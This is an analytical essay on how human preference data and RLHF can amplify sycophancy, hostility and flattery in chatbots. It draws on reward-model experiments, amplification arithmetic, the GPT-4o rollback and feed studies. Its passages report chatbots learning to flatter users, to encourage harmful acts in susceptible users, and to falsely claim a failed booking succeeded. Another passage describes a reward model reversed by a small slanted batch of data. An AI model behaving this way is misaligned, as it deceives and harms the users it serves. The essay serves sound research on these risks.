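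In a further experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the community's name and the time of posting. This improved its predictions of votes, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.717 to 0.752. But when they used it to train Falcon-1B, the model's toxicity rose to 0.100, compared with 0.058 before any training and 0.041 with the original reward model. Its sycophancy rose as well. Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model had learned shortcuts, such as which communities vote generously, and relied less on what makes a reply fit the conversation. They tried this on only two models, and the toxicity of the other, Pythia-1B, fell. This is a good reason not to judge a reward model by how well it predicts votes, but it is weak evidence that information about communities makes chatbots hostile.

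All six models are small by current standards and date from 2023 or 2024. The Pythia models scored between 19 and 25 percent on the knowledge test, where guessing would score 25 percent. The main evidence that the training taught models to "read the room" is a humour test. No model scored above 0.54 on it, and Pythia-1B moved only from 0.500 to 0.501. In the toxicity test, models complete unfinished sentences, so none of these figures measures how the models would answer someone in the middle of an argument.

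### Harm and courtesy in a current reward model

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Dhruv Puri and Nikhil Prakash tested much stronger reward models, trained on 26 million preference pairs. They used 799 requests for advice about subjects such as money, health and relationships, each with one sound reply and one that was plausible but harmful. The unmodified version of the main model, built on Llama, did not score the harmful reply higher in any of the 799 pairs. The average reward gap in favour of the sound reply was 37, and the gap was widest for relationships, at almost 44.

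Courtesy made much less difference. In 1,000 pairs where both replies gave sound medical advice, the same model chose the politer one only 40 percent of the time, and the gap averaged about 1. The politer replies also tended to be vaguer, so this does not necessarily mean that the model penalised politeness itself. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the politer reply thanks the user and sympathises, while the other suggests caffeine withdrawal or eye strain as the cause.

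These results favour the fourth view, but harmful advice need not be hostile. The harmful replies are calm and reasonable in tone, and one merely tells a user to put off joining a pension scheme. Puri and Prakash also wrote the requests so that users never state a belief or plan that a reply could agree with. A reward model that handles these requests well might still favour a bad reply to a furious user who has already decided to cut off a sister.

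They then tested how easily the reward model's preference for sound advice could change. They took 1,000 pairs from one subject, either medicine or finance, marked the harmful reply as better in every pair, and trained the model a little further on them. For comparison, they trained another copy on the 1,000 politeness pairs.

| Version of the reward model | Prefers harmful advice, all subjects | Prefers harmful advice, relationships |
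|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 0% |
| After 1,000 politeness pairs | 9.5% | 2% |
| After 1,000 slanted medical pairs | 87.6% | 55% |
| After 1,000 slanted financial pairs | 97.6% | 90% |

A thousand slanted pairs about money were enough to reverse the model's preferences about relationships, which those pairs did not cover. The reversal was weaker on a separate set of eight broad questions, where the two slanted versions preferred the harmful reply in 17 and 37 percent of pairs. But on the one question about a husband, they preferred it in 69 and 90 percent.

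Every label in these datasets was deliberately wrong, which makes them more lopsided than any ordinary dataset. The experiment shows that a reward model's good judgement depends on its most recent data, and that adding a small, badly skewed batch can ruin it. Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot with the reversed model. In the politeness experiment, rewarding courtesy alone made the reward model slightly more tolerant of harmful advice, possibly because the harmful replies were also the more reassuring ones.

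A developer might not notice the damage, because both slanted versions still beat the unmodified Qwen version on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They scored 78.5 and 79.0, compared with 77.9 for the Qwen version and 83.8 for the original.

### Does a high rank show good social judgement?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined this question in 27 models. Sixteen are dedicated reward models, and the rest are chatbots trained directly on preferences, from which they could derive scores. For 24 models, they could compare the results with scores on the original RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety.

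One test uses short stories in which a person can respect or break a social norm. In one story, Jerry is late for work and cannot find his toothbrush, so he either buys a new one or uses his partner's. The model is given the situation but not the norm. Five leading reward models scored the considerate action higher in 88 to 95 percent of stories. On a separate safety test, they scored the safe reply higher in 84 to 92 percent of pairs. Across the 24 models, those that ranked higher on the benchmark also tended to do better on both tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.76 for the stories and 0.67 for safety.

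This further supports the fourth view, because it suggests that reward models learn ordinary standards of decency along with everything else. However, the benchmark is a rough guide. Among the 13 dedicated reward models with benchmark scores, the correlation between those scores and average performance on the social tests was only 0.48 and no longer significant. Among the five leading models, Eurus-RM-7B had the lowest benchmark score but did best on the stories.

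The models did worse on subtler forms of hostility. On the safety test, four of the five leading models scored lowest on discrimination, a category that includes slights and microaggressions. They scored 76 to 86 percent there, compared with 90 to 96 percent on requests involving private or dangerous information. Higher-ranked models were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred sentences that fitted a gender stereotype, and none preferred the opposite. A reward model with that bias could easily favour a reply that blames the wrong partner in a couple's quarrel.

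The wording of a test can also matter more than the model's rank. INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest benchmark score, chose the morally acceptable action in 39.4 percent of one set of everyday cases when the prompt was a question about whether an action was acceptable. It did so in 99.6 percent of the same cases when the prompt was a request to describe an acceptable action. Ghazaryan and Dönmez reasonably treat the low figure as a flaw in the test. The gap also means that poor and excellent scores for social judgement need checking under more than one wording, and that a reward model needs testing on the conversations it will have to judge, whatever its leaderboard position.

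### Calm replies that escalate

Most of these tests check for abusive language, unsafe content or bad advice, but a reply can make a quarrel worse without containing any of them. In the wedding example, a toxicity detector would probably give the gentle reply and the blunt one similar scores, although one encourages the woman to wait and the other tells her to ring her sister tonight.

*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) instead scores whether conflict grows or subsides during a conversation. In one example, a chatbot answered a complaint by immediately listing practical solutions, which is not hostile, but it scored −1, meaning the conflict had escalated. The same chatbot scored +2 when instructed to use nonviolent communication, a method that acknowledges feelings before proposing remedies. Another model,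 DeepSeek-V3, assigned the scores, and the study changed the chatbot's instructions rather than its reward, so it offers no evidence about what raters prefer.

Few tests of preference data or reward models pair an escalating reply with a de-escalating one to the same conflict. A fair test would use a quarrel such as the one between the sisters, with two replies that are equally polite, long and confident, one advising the woman to wait and the other to call. Raters' dislike of abuse would not help them choose between the two, and a reward model that had learned only to penalise abuse would have no basis for scoring the advice to call higher.

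## Whether a small bias in the labels becomes a large one in the chatbot

Most of the measured label biases are small. In HH-RLHF, when exactly one of two replies wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose that reply 58 percent of the time, and chosen and rejected replies differed little in hostility. Training can enlarge such a bias, although sceptics can fairly say that a chatbot with a bias of the original size would be hard to tell from one without it. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely instead of simply reproducing the proportions in the labels, so a slight advantage that applies in every conversation can change a chatbot a great deal if the training is strong enough.

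### The arithmetic of a slight advantage

Reinforcement learning maximises a reply's reward r(y) minus a charge for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over every possible reply y to a single message, with b for the size of the charge, that quantity is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − b · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ],

where π₀(y) and π(y) are again the reply's probabilities before and after training.

Adding a little probability to reply y changes this total at the rate r(y) − b · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − b. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase has to come out of other replies. At the optimum no such swap brings a gain, which means that the rate is the same for every reply. If that shared rate is c, then

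log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = r(y)/b − (b + c)/b,

and taking the exponential of both sides gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z.

Z is a single number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's new probability is therefore its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose 17 percent of the starting model's replies are provocative, the rate at which ordinary BlenderBot was controversial. Suppose also that provocative replies score 0.20 higher than courteous ones of the same quality, which means raters prefer them 55 times in 100. The starting odds of a provocative reply are 17/83, or 0.205, and training multiplies them by exp(0.20/b).

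| Size of the charge, b | Odds multiplied by | Provocative replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 92% |

The same labels can produce a chatbot that is slightly ruder than before or one that is rude most of the time. For wrongful agreement, where the gap is 0.32, the odds of agreeing would nearly double at b = 0.5 and rise about 25-fold at b = 0.1.

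A slight bias against provocative replies grows in the same way. If they scored 0.20 lower, their share would fall from 17 to 12 percent at b = 0.5 and to under 3 percent at b = 0.1. So if preference data mostly penalise hostility, as some people think, even a faint penalty in the labels could make a chatbot much milder. The direction of the bias matters most, but it is hard to establish when the bias is close to zero.

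The value of b means little by itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing b by that number. Two reward models can rank every pair of replies the same way and still produce different chatbots, because one spreads its scores further apart. The formula also describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. A real reward model may also learn a bias larger or smaller than the one in its labels.

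### Picking the best of 20

Best-of-n sampling can raise the share of provocative replies only up to a ceiling. If 17 percent of candidates are provocative and the policy draws them independently, a batch of 20 has a 2.4 percent chance (0.83²⁰) of containing none. If the reward model always scored provocation highest, the chatbot would therefore send a provocative reply about 98 percent of the time. With four candidates, the number that Chai used, the ceiling is about 53 percent. The ceiling is lower if provocative candidates cluster in certain conversations, as they probably do.

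The BlenderBot version that maximised the chance of a reply was far below this ceiling, at 24.5 percent. If the scores of controversial and other candidates follow bell curves of the same width, the controversial ones need an average lead of about a quarter of a standard deviation to raise their share from 17 to 24.5 percent. But Pang and colleagues did not use the classifier for reinforcement learning, which can change a policy much more than choosing among 20 drafts can. They mention the risk that a policy would exploit the classifier's mistakes.

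### When training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this reasoning into a set of theorems. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed, but their main result applies to any property that a reply either has or lacks. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies with the property. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/b) among those replies and m₀ the average among the rest. Training then changes the share by

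p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / ( p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ ).

The share rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. In the worked example at b = 0.1, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the formula gives a rise of 43 points, from 17 to 60 percent. If the starting model never or always produces a given kind of reply, p(1 − p) is zero and the share does not change. Training has little to amplify when the starting model already gives the right answer a high probability and almost never endorses the user's mistake.

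When training is gentle (b is large), the condition is that agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this back to the labels. For each pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, then average across all pairings. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, gentle training increases sycophancy when this average is positive and reduces it when negative.

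Light training can make a chatbot less sycophantic even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so foolish that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would reduce sycophancy. Auditors who measure only how often agreeing replies win can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

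Stronger training can also reverse the effect of gentler training, because lowering b in exp(r/b) gives much more weight to a few very high scores. Suppose half of the starting model's replies endorse the user's mistake and score 1, and the other half correct it. Of the corrections, 99 in 100 score 0, but one is so clear that it scores 3. At b = 1, the share of agreeing replies rises from 50 to 70 percent. At b = 0.25, it falls to 3 percent, because the model now gives the excellent correction nearly every time. If the rare high-scoring reply is instead an unusually charming piece of flattery, stronger training can increase agreement after gentler training has reduced it. A developer who tests a lightly trained version therefore cannot assume that a heavily trained one will behave the same way.

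Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they told a chatbot to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake. Three open reward models scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When a separate chatbot used best-of-n sampling, its sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the rest.

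This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the scores predicted the direction of change in a model that had not written the scored replies. It is weaker evidence that training makes chatbots more sycophantic overall, because the reward models favoured corrections on most questions. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may have differed in warmth or confidence as well as agreement. The questions also had known answers, unlike most questions people ask about a quarrel.

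The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from adding to sycophancy is

λ = b · log( m₁ / m₀ ),

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. When agreeing replies have a constant advantage of 0.20, this works out at 0.20, which simply cancels the advantage. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Shapira and colleagues prove this but do not test it, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

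The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement and a list of messages in which the user is wrong. Both are feasible for trivia but harder when a woman says her sister overreacted. Somebody would first have to decide whether the sister did, and a polite reply can endorse the woman's account without saying so. Training may also exploit whatever the detector misses. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the related argument that correcting one bias can redirect training pressure towards another.

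### Amplification in open models

In the three open models that Yang and colleagues followed, sycophancy rose only slightly or not at all during preference training. A larger rise would be expected if preference training routinely turned small biases into large ones, but the bias in the labels may have been slight or the training gentle. Some scores also had little room to rise. On a test of whether models echo the user's opinions, SmolLM3 already scored 91.8 percent before preference training, and its score did not change. OLMo 3's largest increase on the same test, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check, so human preferences are not the only possible source of amplification.

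Given these findings, Shapira and colleagues' correction could have only a limited effect. It stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start, but most of the sycophancy in these models was already there.

Results also depend on which kind of sycophancy researchers test. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even the raw models leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. But the raw models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up correct answers more readily than the raw model it came from. In Tülu 3 this habit was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and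 preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage, so the effect of preference training appears to depend on how it is done.

Yao and colleagues also explain why simple counts of changed answers can mislead. Later training made models about two to twenty times more confident in their answers, measured by the gap in log-odds between the first and second choice. A more confident model changes its answer less often, even if the user's suggestion sways it as much as before.

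The training method matters too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) started from OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning and trained it in several ways. Training on preferred and rejected replies together made the model more sycophantic. Imitating only the preferred replies produced less than half of that rise, while all six methods that used both kinds of reply matched or exceeded it. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. If sycophancy can spread through the contrast between two neutral-looking replies, as the paper's title suggests, counting the flattering replies in a dataset will underestimate the risk.

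### Meta's test of rewarding hearts

Meta ran one of the few public tests in which a developer varied the weight of a user signal and measured the results on real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on a third model that predicted heart reactions. Training repeatedly generated four candidate replies, picked the best, and penalised drift from the starting model. Each version then answered at least a million messages.

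| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The margins of error are wide because hearts are rare. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 19 percent for the smaller increase and from 19 to 37 percent for the larger one. Safety scores fell slightly in both versions trained on hearts.

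The goodbyes are a clear case of amplification. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. In the version with the strongest heart reward, such replies became almost four times as common, though they were still rare because they had been very rare to begin with. Goodbyes also appeared where they didn't fit. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

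Han and colleagues report that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they do not mention any increase in hostility. Rewarding a positive reaction produced needless goodbyes rather than the provocation that critics of engagement rewards predict.

Han and colleagues measured tone but not agreement, so their test does not show whether the chatbot also became more affirming. Flattery and kindness would have looked much the same in their results. Relationship support was among the uses in which hearts increased most, and a user in the middle of a quarrel may well give a heart to a reply that takes their side.

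### Training that finds the susceptible user

An average can also hide a strong bias that affects only a few people. The exponential formula applies to each message separately, and a message often reveals something about its sender. Suppose that harmful encouragement has a reward advantage of 3 with 2 percent of users and a disadvantage of 0.1 with everyone else. The average advantage is about −0.04, so an audit of the whole dataset would find that users slightly dislike it. But if the policy can recognise the 2 percent, then at b = 0.5 the odds that it gives them harmful encouragement rise about 400-fold, while other users see slightly less of it.

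Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence, and some rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging these users. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

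At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2 percent of users gave such feedback, and those users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, as long as some other clue set them apart.

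The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect a problem with the harmful chatbots, and when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

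The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are in real life or how strongly they reward bad advice. The models are also old and small by the standards of 2026, although similar behaviour appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model from another family. The experiment does show that feedback from a small minority can shape how a chatbot treats that minority without affecting its average behaviour much. People in bitter quarrels might be such a minority, because they are easy to recognise from what they write and many of them want to hear that they are right.

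### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a commercial chatbot. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the company had seen that the model was too eager to please, and it changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. The model could make angry users angrier by affirming them, without insulting anyone.

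The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

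A new signal doesn't need a large weight to have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores flattery 0.10 lower than honesty and user ratings score it 0.30 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, flattery's overall advantage is 0.30w − 0.10(1 − w), which is zero when w is 0.25. Training gradually removes flattery when w is just below 0.25 and adds more when w is just above it. Several changes that each look harmless can together make flattery's overall advantage positive, which fits OpenAI's description of what happened.

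OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and the company trusted them over the testers. Such trials were a poor check on faults in the reward because they rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, one of the signals the update had trained the model to earn.

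Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try models early, and collect feedback in ways that give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up ratings.

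The episode shows that a commercial chatbot can change noticeably in a single update. OpenAI thinks user ratings contributed to the change, but called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post reports a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

No single experiment has followed one bias from the labels to the finished chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces a different rater bias through the same stages, says the size of its effect in actual systems has yet to be measured. Shapira and colleagues connected reward scores to behaviour, but only for factual questions and without measuring the raters' bias. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, but could not vary the labels or the strength of the training.

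A decisive version would begin with several thousand real quarrels. For each, raters would compare two replies that are equally long, clear and confident but differ in one property, such as whether they provoke the other person or take the user's side. Their choices would give the reward gap d for that property. The researchers would then train copies of the same model at several values of b, leaving the reward scale alone, and count how often each copy produced such replies to new quarrels. If p is the share before training and p′ the share afterwards, the exponential formula predicts that

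log( p′/(1 − p′) ) − log( p/(1 − p) ) = d/b.

The results should lie on a straight line with slope d when plotted against 1/b. A flat line would support the view that small biases stay small. A slope greater than d would mean that the reward model had exaggerated the raters' preference, or that the property tends to occur with something else they like. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to train a second set of copies on the same pairs, with the labels rebalanced so that neither kind of reply won more often. They would also have to report results separately for the angriest and most dependent users, since the simulation by Williams and colleagues suggests that the overall average could look reassuring while those users received much worse advice.

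## Whether a choice or a click shows what a person wants

Suppose the woman barred from her sister's wedding clicks the heart under the reply that tells her to wait for an apology. A month later the sisters are still not speaking, and she wishes the chatbot had told her to call her sister. A developer could train a reward model on either reaction. People who agree about every measurement of reward models can still disagree about which reaction to use, because they disagree about what a choice reveals.

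### Whose judgement counts

Economists tend to trust what people do over what they say, since a choice at least commits the person to something. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, or may reflect a wish to please whoever is asking.

There is also a moral argument for trusting choices. The woman, unlike the developer, knows her sister, their history and how much she can bear to hear tonight. She may want comfort now and advice tomorrow. A developer who trains a chatbot to urge apologies regardless is applying one view of family life to millions of strangers. This is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude.ai users gave more thumbs-up than usual to potentially harmful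 conversations, and they concede that this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also argue that replacing a user's values with the chatbot's, even with good intentions, risks disempowering the user.

The opposing argument is that a person's immediate reaction is often a poor guide to what they would endorse after thinking it over. People can answer an insult without wanting more insults, or like a piece of advice before seeing what happens when they follow it. On this view, training on users' later judgements isn't paternalism, because the standard is still their own opinion, formed with more information.

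Sharma and colleagues' data show both the appeal of this argument and a problem with it. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted on the chatbot's judgement in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average, though this is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret itself. But later reflection can correct a mistake only if the person discovers it. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up than average, and most of those users went on believing it.

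### What feeds amplify and what readers say they want

The clearest evidence that people's behaviour can differ from what they say they want comes from social media feeds, not chatbots. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

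The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets typically vary.

| What participants judged | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
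| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The comparison feed came from accounts participants had chosen to follow, so their taste in accounts cannot explain the extra anger.

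Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. Even so, the result suggests that asking people to reflect can reduce the general level of anger without reducing their tolerance for attacks on their opponents.

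A newer audit suggests that some clicks reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these correlated slightly negatively with their values, at −0.15.

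Likes correlated with users' values at 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and reposts correlated more strongly. Replies had correlations of −0.07 and 0.06. People apparently like posts they agree with but reply to many they don't agree with. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but X's published code has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The figures for likes and replies rest on just 961 reactions from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

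Chatbot data show a similar contrast. BlenderBot's replies were more controversial when selected to draw any further message from the user than when selected to draw a joyful one, and rewarding hearts at Meta produced cheerful replies and goodbyes. Someone who thinks choices show what people want could therefore accept all the evidence against counting replies and still trust deliberate signals such as hearts and side-by-side votes. The comparison with feeds is limited, though, because a feed selects from what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes for one person, who can tell it to stop.

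### Toxic replies that win with a low average

Deliberate judgements can also show conflicting preferences. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, found this in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,394 people from 74 countries and 21 language models. Each participant opened a conversation and saw two to four replies from different models. They rated each reply on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

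The study covers 7,960 conversations in English. In 2,427 of them, participants chose to discuss something they considered controversial. In another 2,440 they discussed something related to their values, and the remaining 3,093 could be about anything.

Kyrychenko and colleagues scored the replies with Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, a program that estimates the probability that a text has a given quality. They scored toxicity, which the program defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion, and qualities associated with constructive discussion, including reasoning, nuance, curiosity, compassion and respect. The researchers estimated how each quality affected a reply's chance of being the top choice and, separately, the logarithm of its rating, holding the other qualities constant.

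In controversial conversations, toxicity raised the odds of being the top choice, with a coefficient of 0.914 for a rise from 0 to 1 in the estimated probability of toxicity. A ten-point rise in that probability therefore multiplies the odds by exp(0.0914), an increase of about 9.6 percent. The paper reports 14.9 percent because the researchers calculated exp(0.914) − 1 and divided by ten, which wrongly treats an exponential relationship as linear. The table uses the correct conversion throughout and marks an effect as unclear where it missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence.

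| Ten-point rise in | Odds of top choice, all conversations | Odds of top choice, controversial | Rating, all conversations | Rating, controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | +7.6% | +9.6% | −6.4% | −6.3% |
| Reasoning and nuance | +10.9% | +15.6% | +12.9% | +17.0% |
| Curiosity | +3.3% | unclear | −1.6% | −2.8% |
| Compassion | unclear | unclear | +1.8% | unclear |
| Respect | unclear | unclear | unclear | −3.6% |
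| Personal stories | −4.3% | −6.8% | −6.3% | −7.9% |

More toxic replies were more likely to be the top choice but also received lower ratings, both overall and in controversial conversations. Both results came from the same people using the same slider, yet a developer would reward toxicity by training on the top choices and penalise it by training on the ratings.

Toxicity's effect on winning is small and uncertain. A ten-point rise in toxicity would raise a reply's chance of being the top choice from 25 percent to about 26.8 percent. With a standard error of 0.392, the 95 percent range for the increase in odds is roughly 1.5 to 18 percent, and the effect was unclear in the other two kinds of conversation. The evidence that toxicity lowers ratings is stronger. Reasoning and nuance improved both a reply's ratings and its chance of winning, and they raised that chance by more than toxicity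 did.

Participants who wrote toxic prompts rated toxic replies higher than other participants did. This interaction has a coefficient of 0.244, compared with an overall penalty of 0.659 for toxic replies, so a toxic prompt probably reduced the penalty without reversing it. Toxic prompts also got replies that were both more toxic and more compassionate. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that a chatbot adapted to each user could create a cycle in which hostile users get increasingly hostile replies.

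### How a divisive reply can win

One possible cause is that toxic replies divide people. In an invented example, raters choose among four replies. One is divisive: 40 percent of raters score it 90 and the other 60 percent score it 20, for an average of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48. Everyone scores the three mild replies near 60. The divisive reply has the lowest average but is chosen most often, because 40 percent of raters prefer it while the rest split evenly among the mild replies, giving each 20 percent.

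Taking the logarithm of the ratings, as Kyrychenko and colleagues did, would widen the gap between the averages, because a fall from 60 to 20 counts for more on a log scale than a rise from 60 to 90. The divisive reply's average would then be equivalent to a score of about 36.

Depending on how the developer records these opinions, a reward model could learn to favour either the divisive reply or the mild ones. Suppose the developer turns each choice into three pairs, marking the chosen reply as better than each of the others. Out of 100 raters, 40 put the divisive reply above a particular mild one and 20 put that mild one above it. The other 40 chose a different mild reply, so their data don't compare these two. The divisive reply wins by two to one, a reward gap of 0.69 in its favour. If all 100 raters had compared the two replies directly, it would have lost by 60 to 40, a gap of 0.41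 against it. Full rankings like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT would avoid this problem.

Kyrychenko and colleagues did not test this explanation. A good first step would be to look at the spread of scores for toxic replies in PRISM. Other causes are possible. Users pick their top choice from replies within one conversation, whereas the analysis of ratings also compares replies across conversations, and people may give every reply a low score when the subject is unpleasant. The program may also give a higher toxicity score to a reply that discusses an ugly subject plainly. Or the winning replies may have taken the user's side on a controversial question and been rude about the other side, in which case users were rewarding agreement as much as rudeness.

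PRISM contains some of the information needed to separate these explanations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that participants said in a survey how important various qualities were to them in general, and said after a conversation how much each quality had affected their choice. Comparing these answers would show whether people who say they value respect give it less weight when a reply agrees with them.

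### Raters who change their minds

Several studies from 2026 suggest that people often barely have a preference to reveal, although both sides of the dispute over choices and reflection assume that they do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, the chance that two picks match is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. The result therefore fits people who have real preferences but depart from them one time in five, although ten participants are too few for a precise estimate.

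Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw a bleaker conclusion from PRISM. They compared the scores one person gave to replies to nearly identical prompts, and 136 of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 cases, the scores were far apart even though the prompt, reply and model were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these concerned content too trivial for anyone to have a real preference about, and that another 14, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, could reasonably strike the same person differently on different days.

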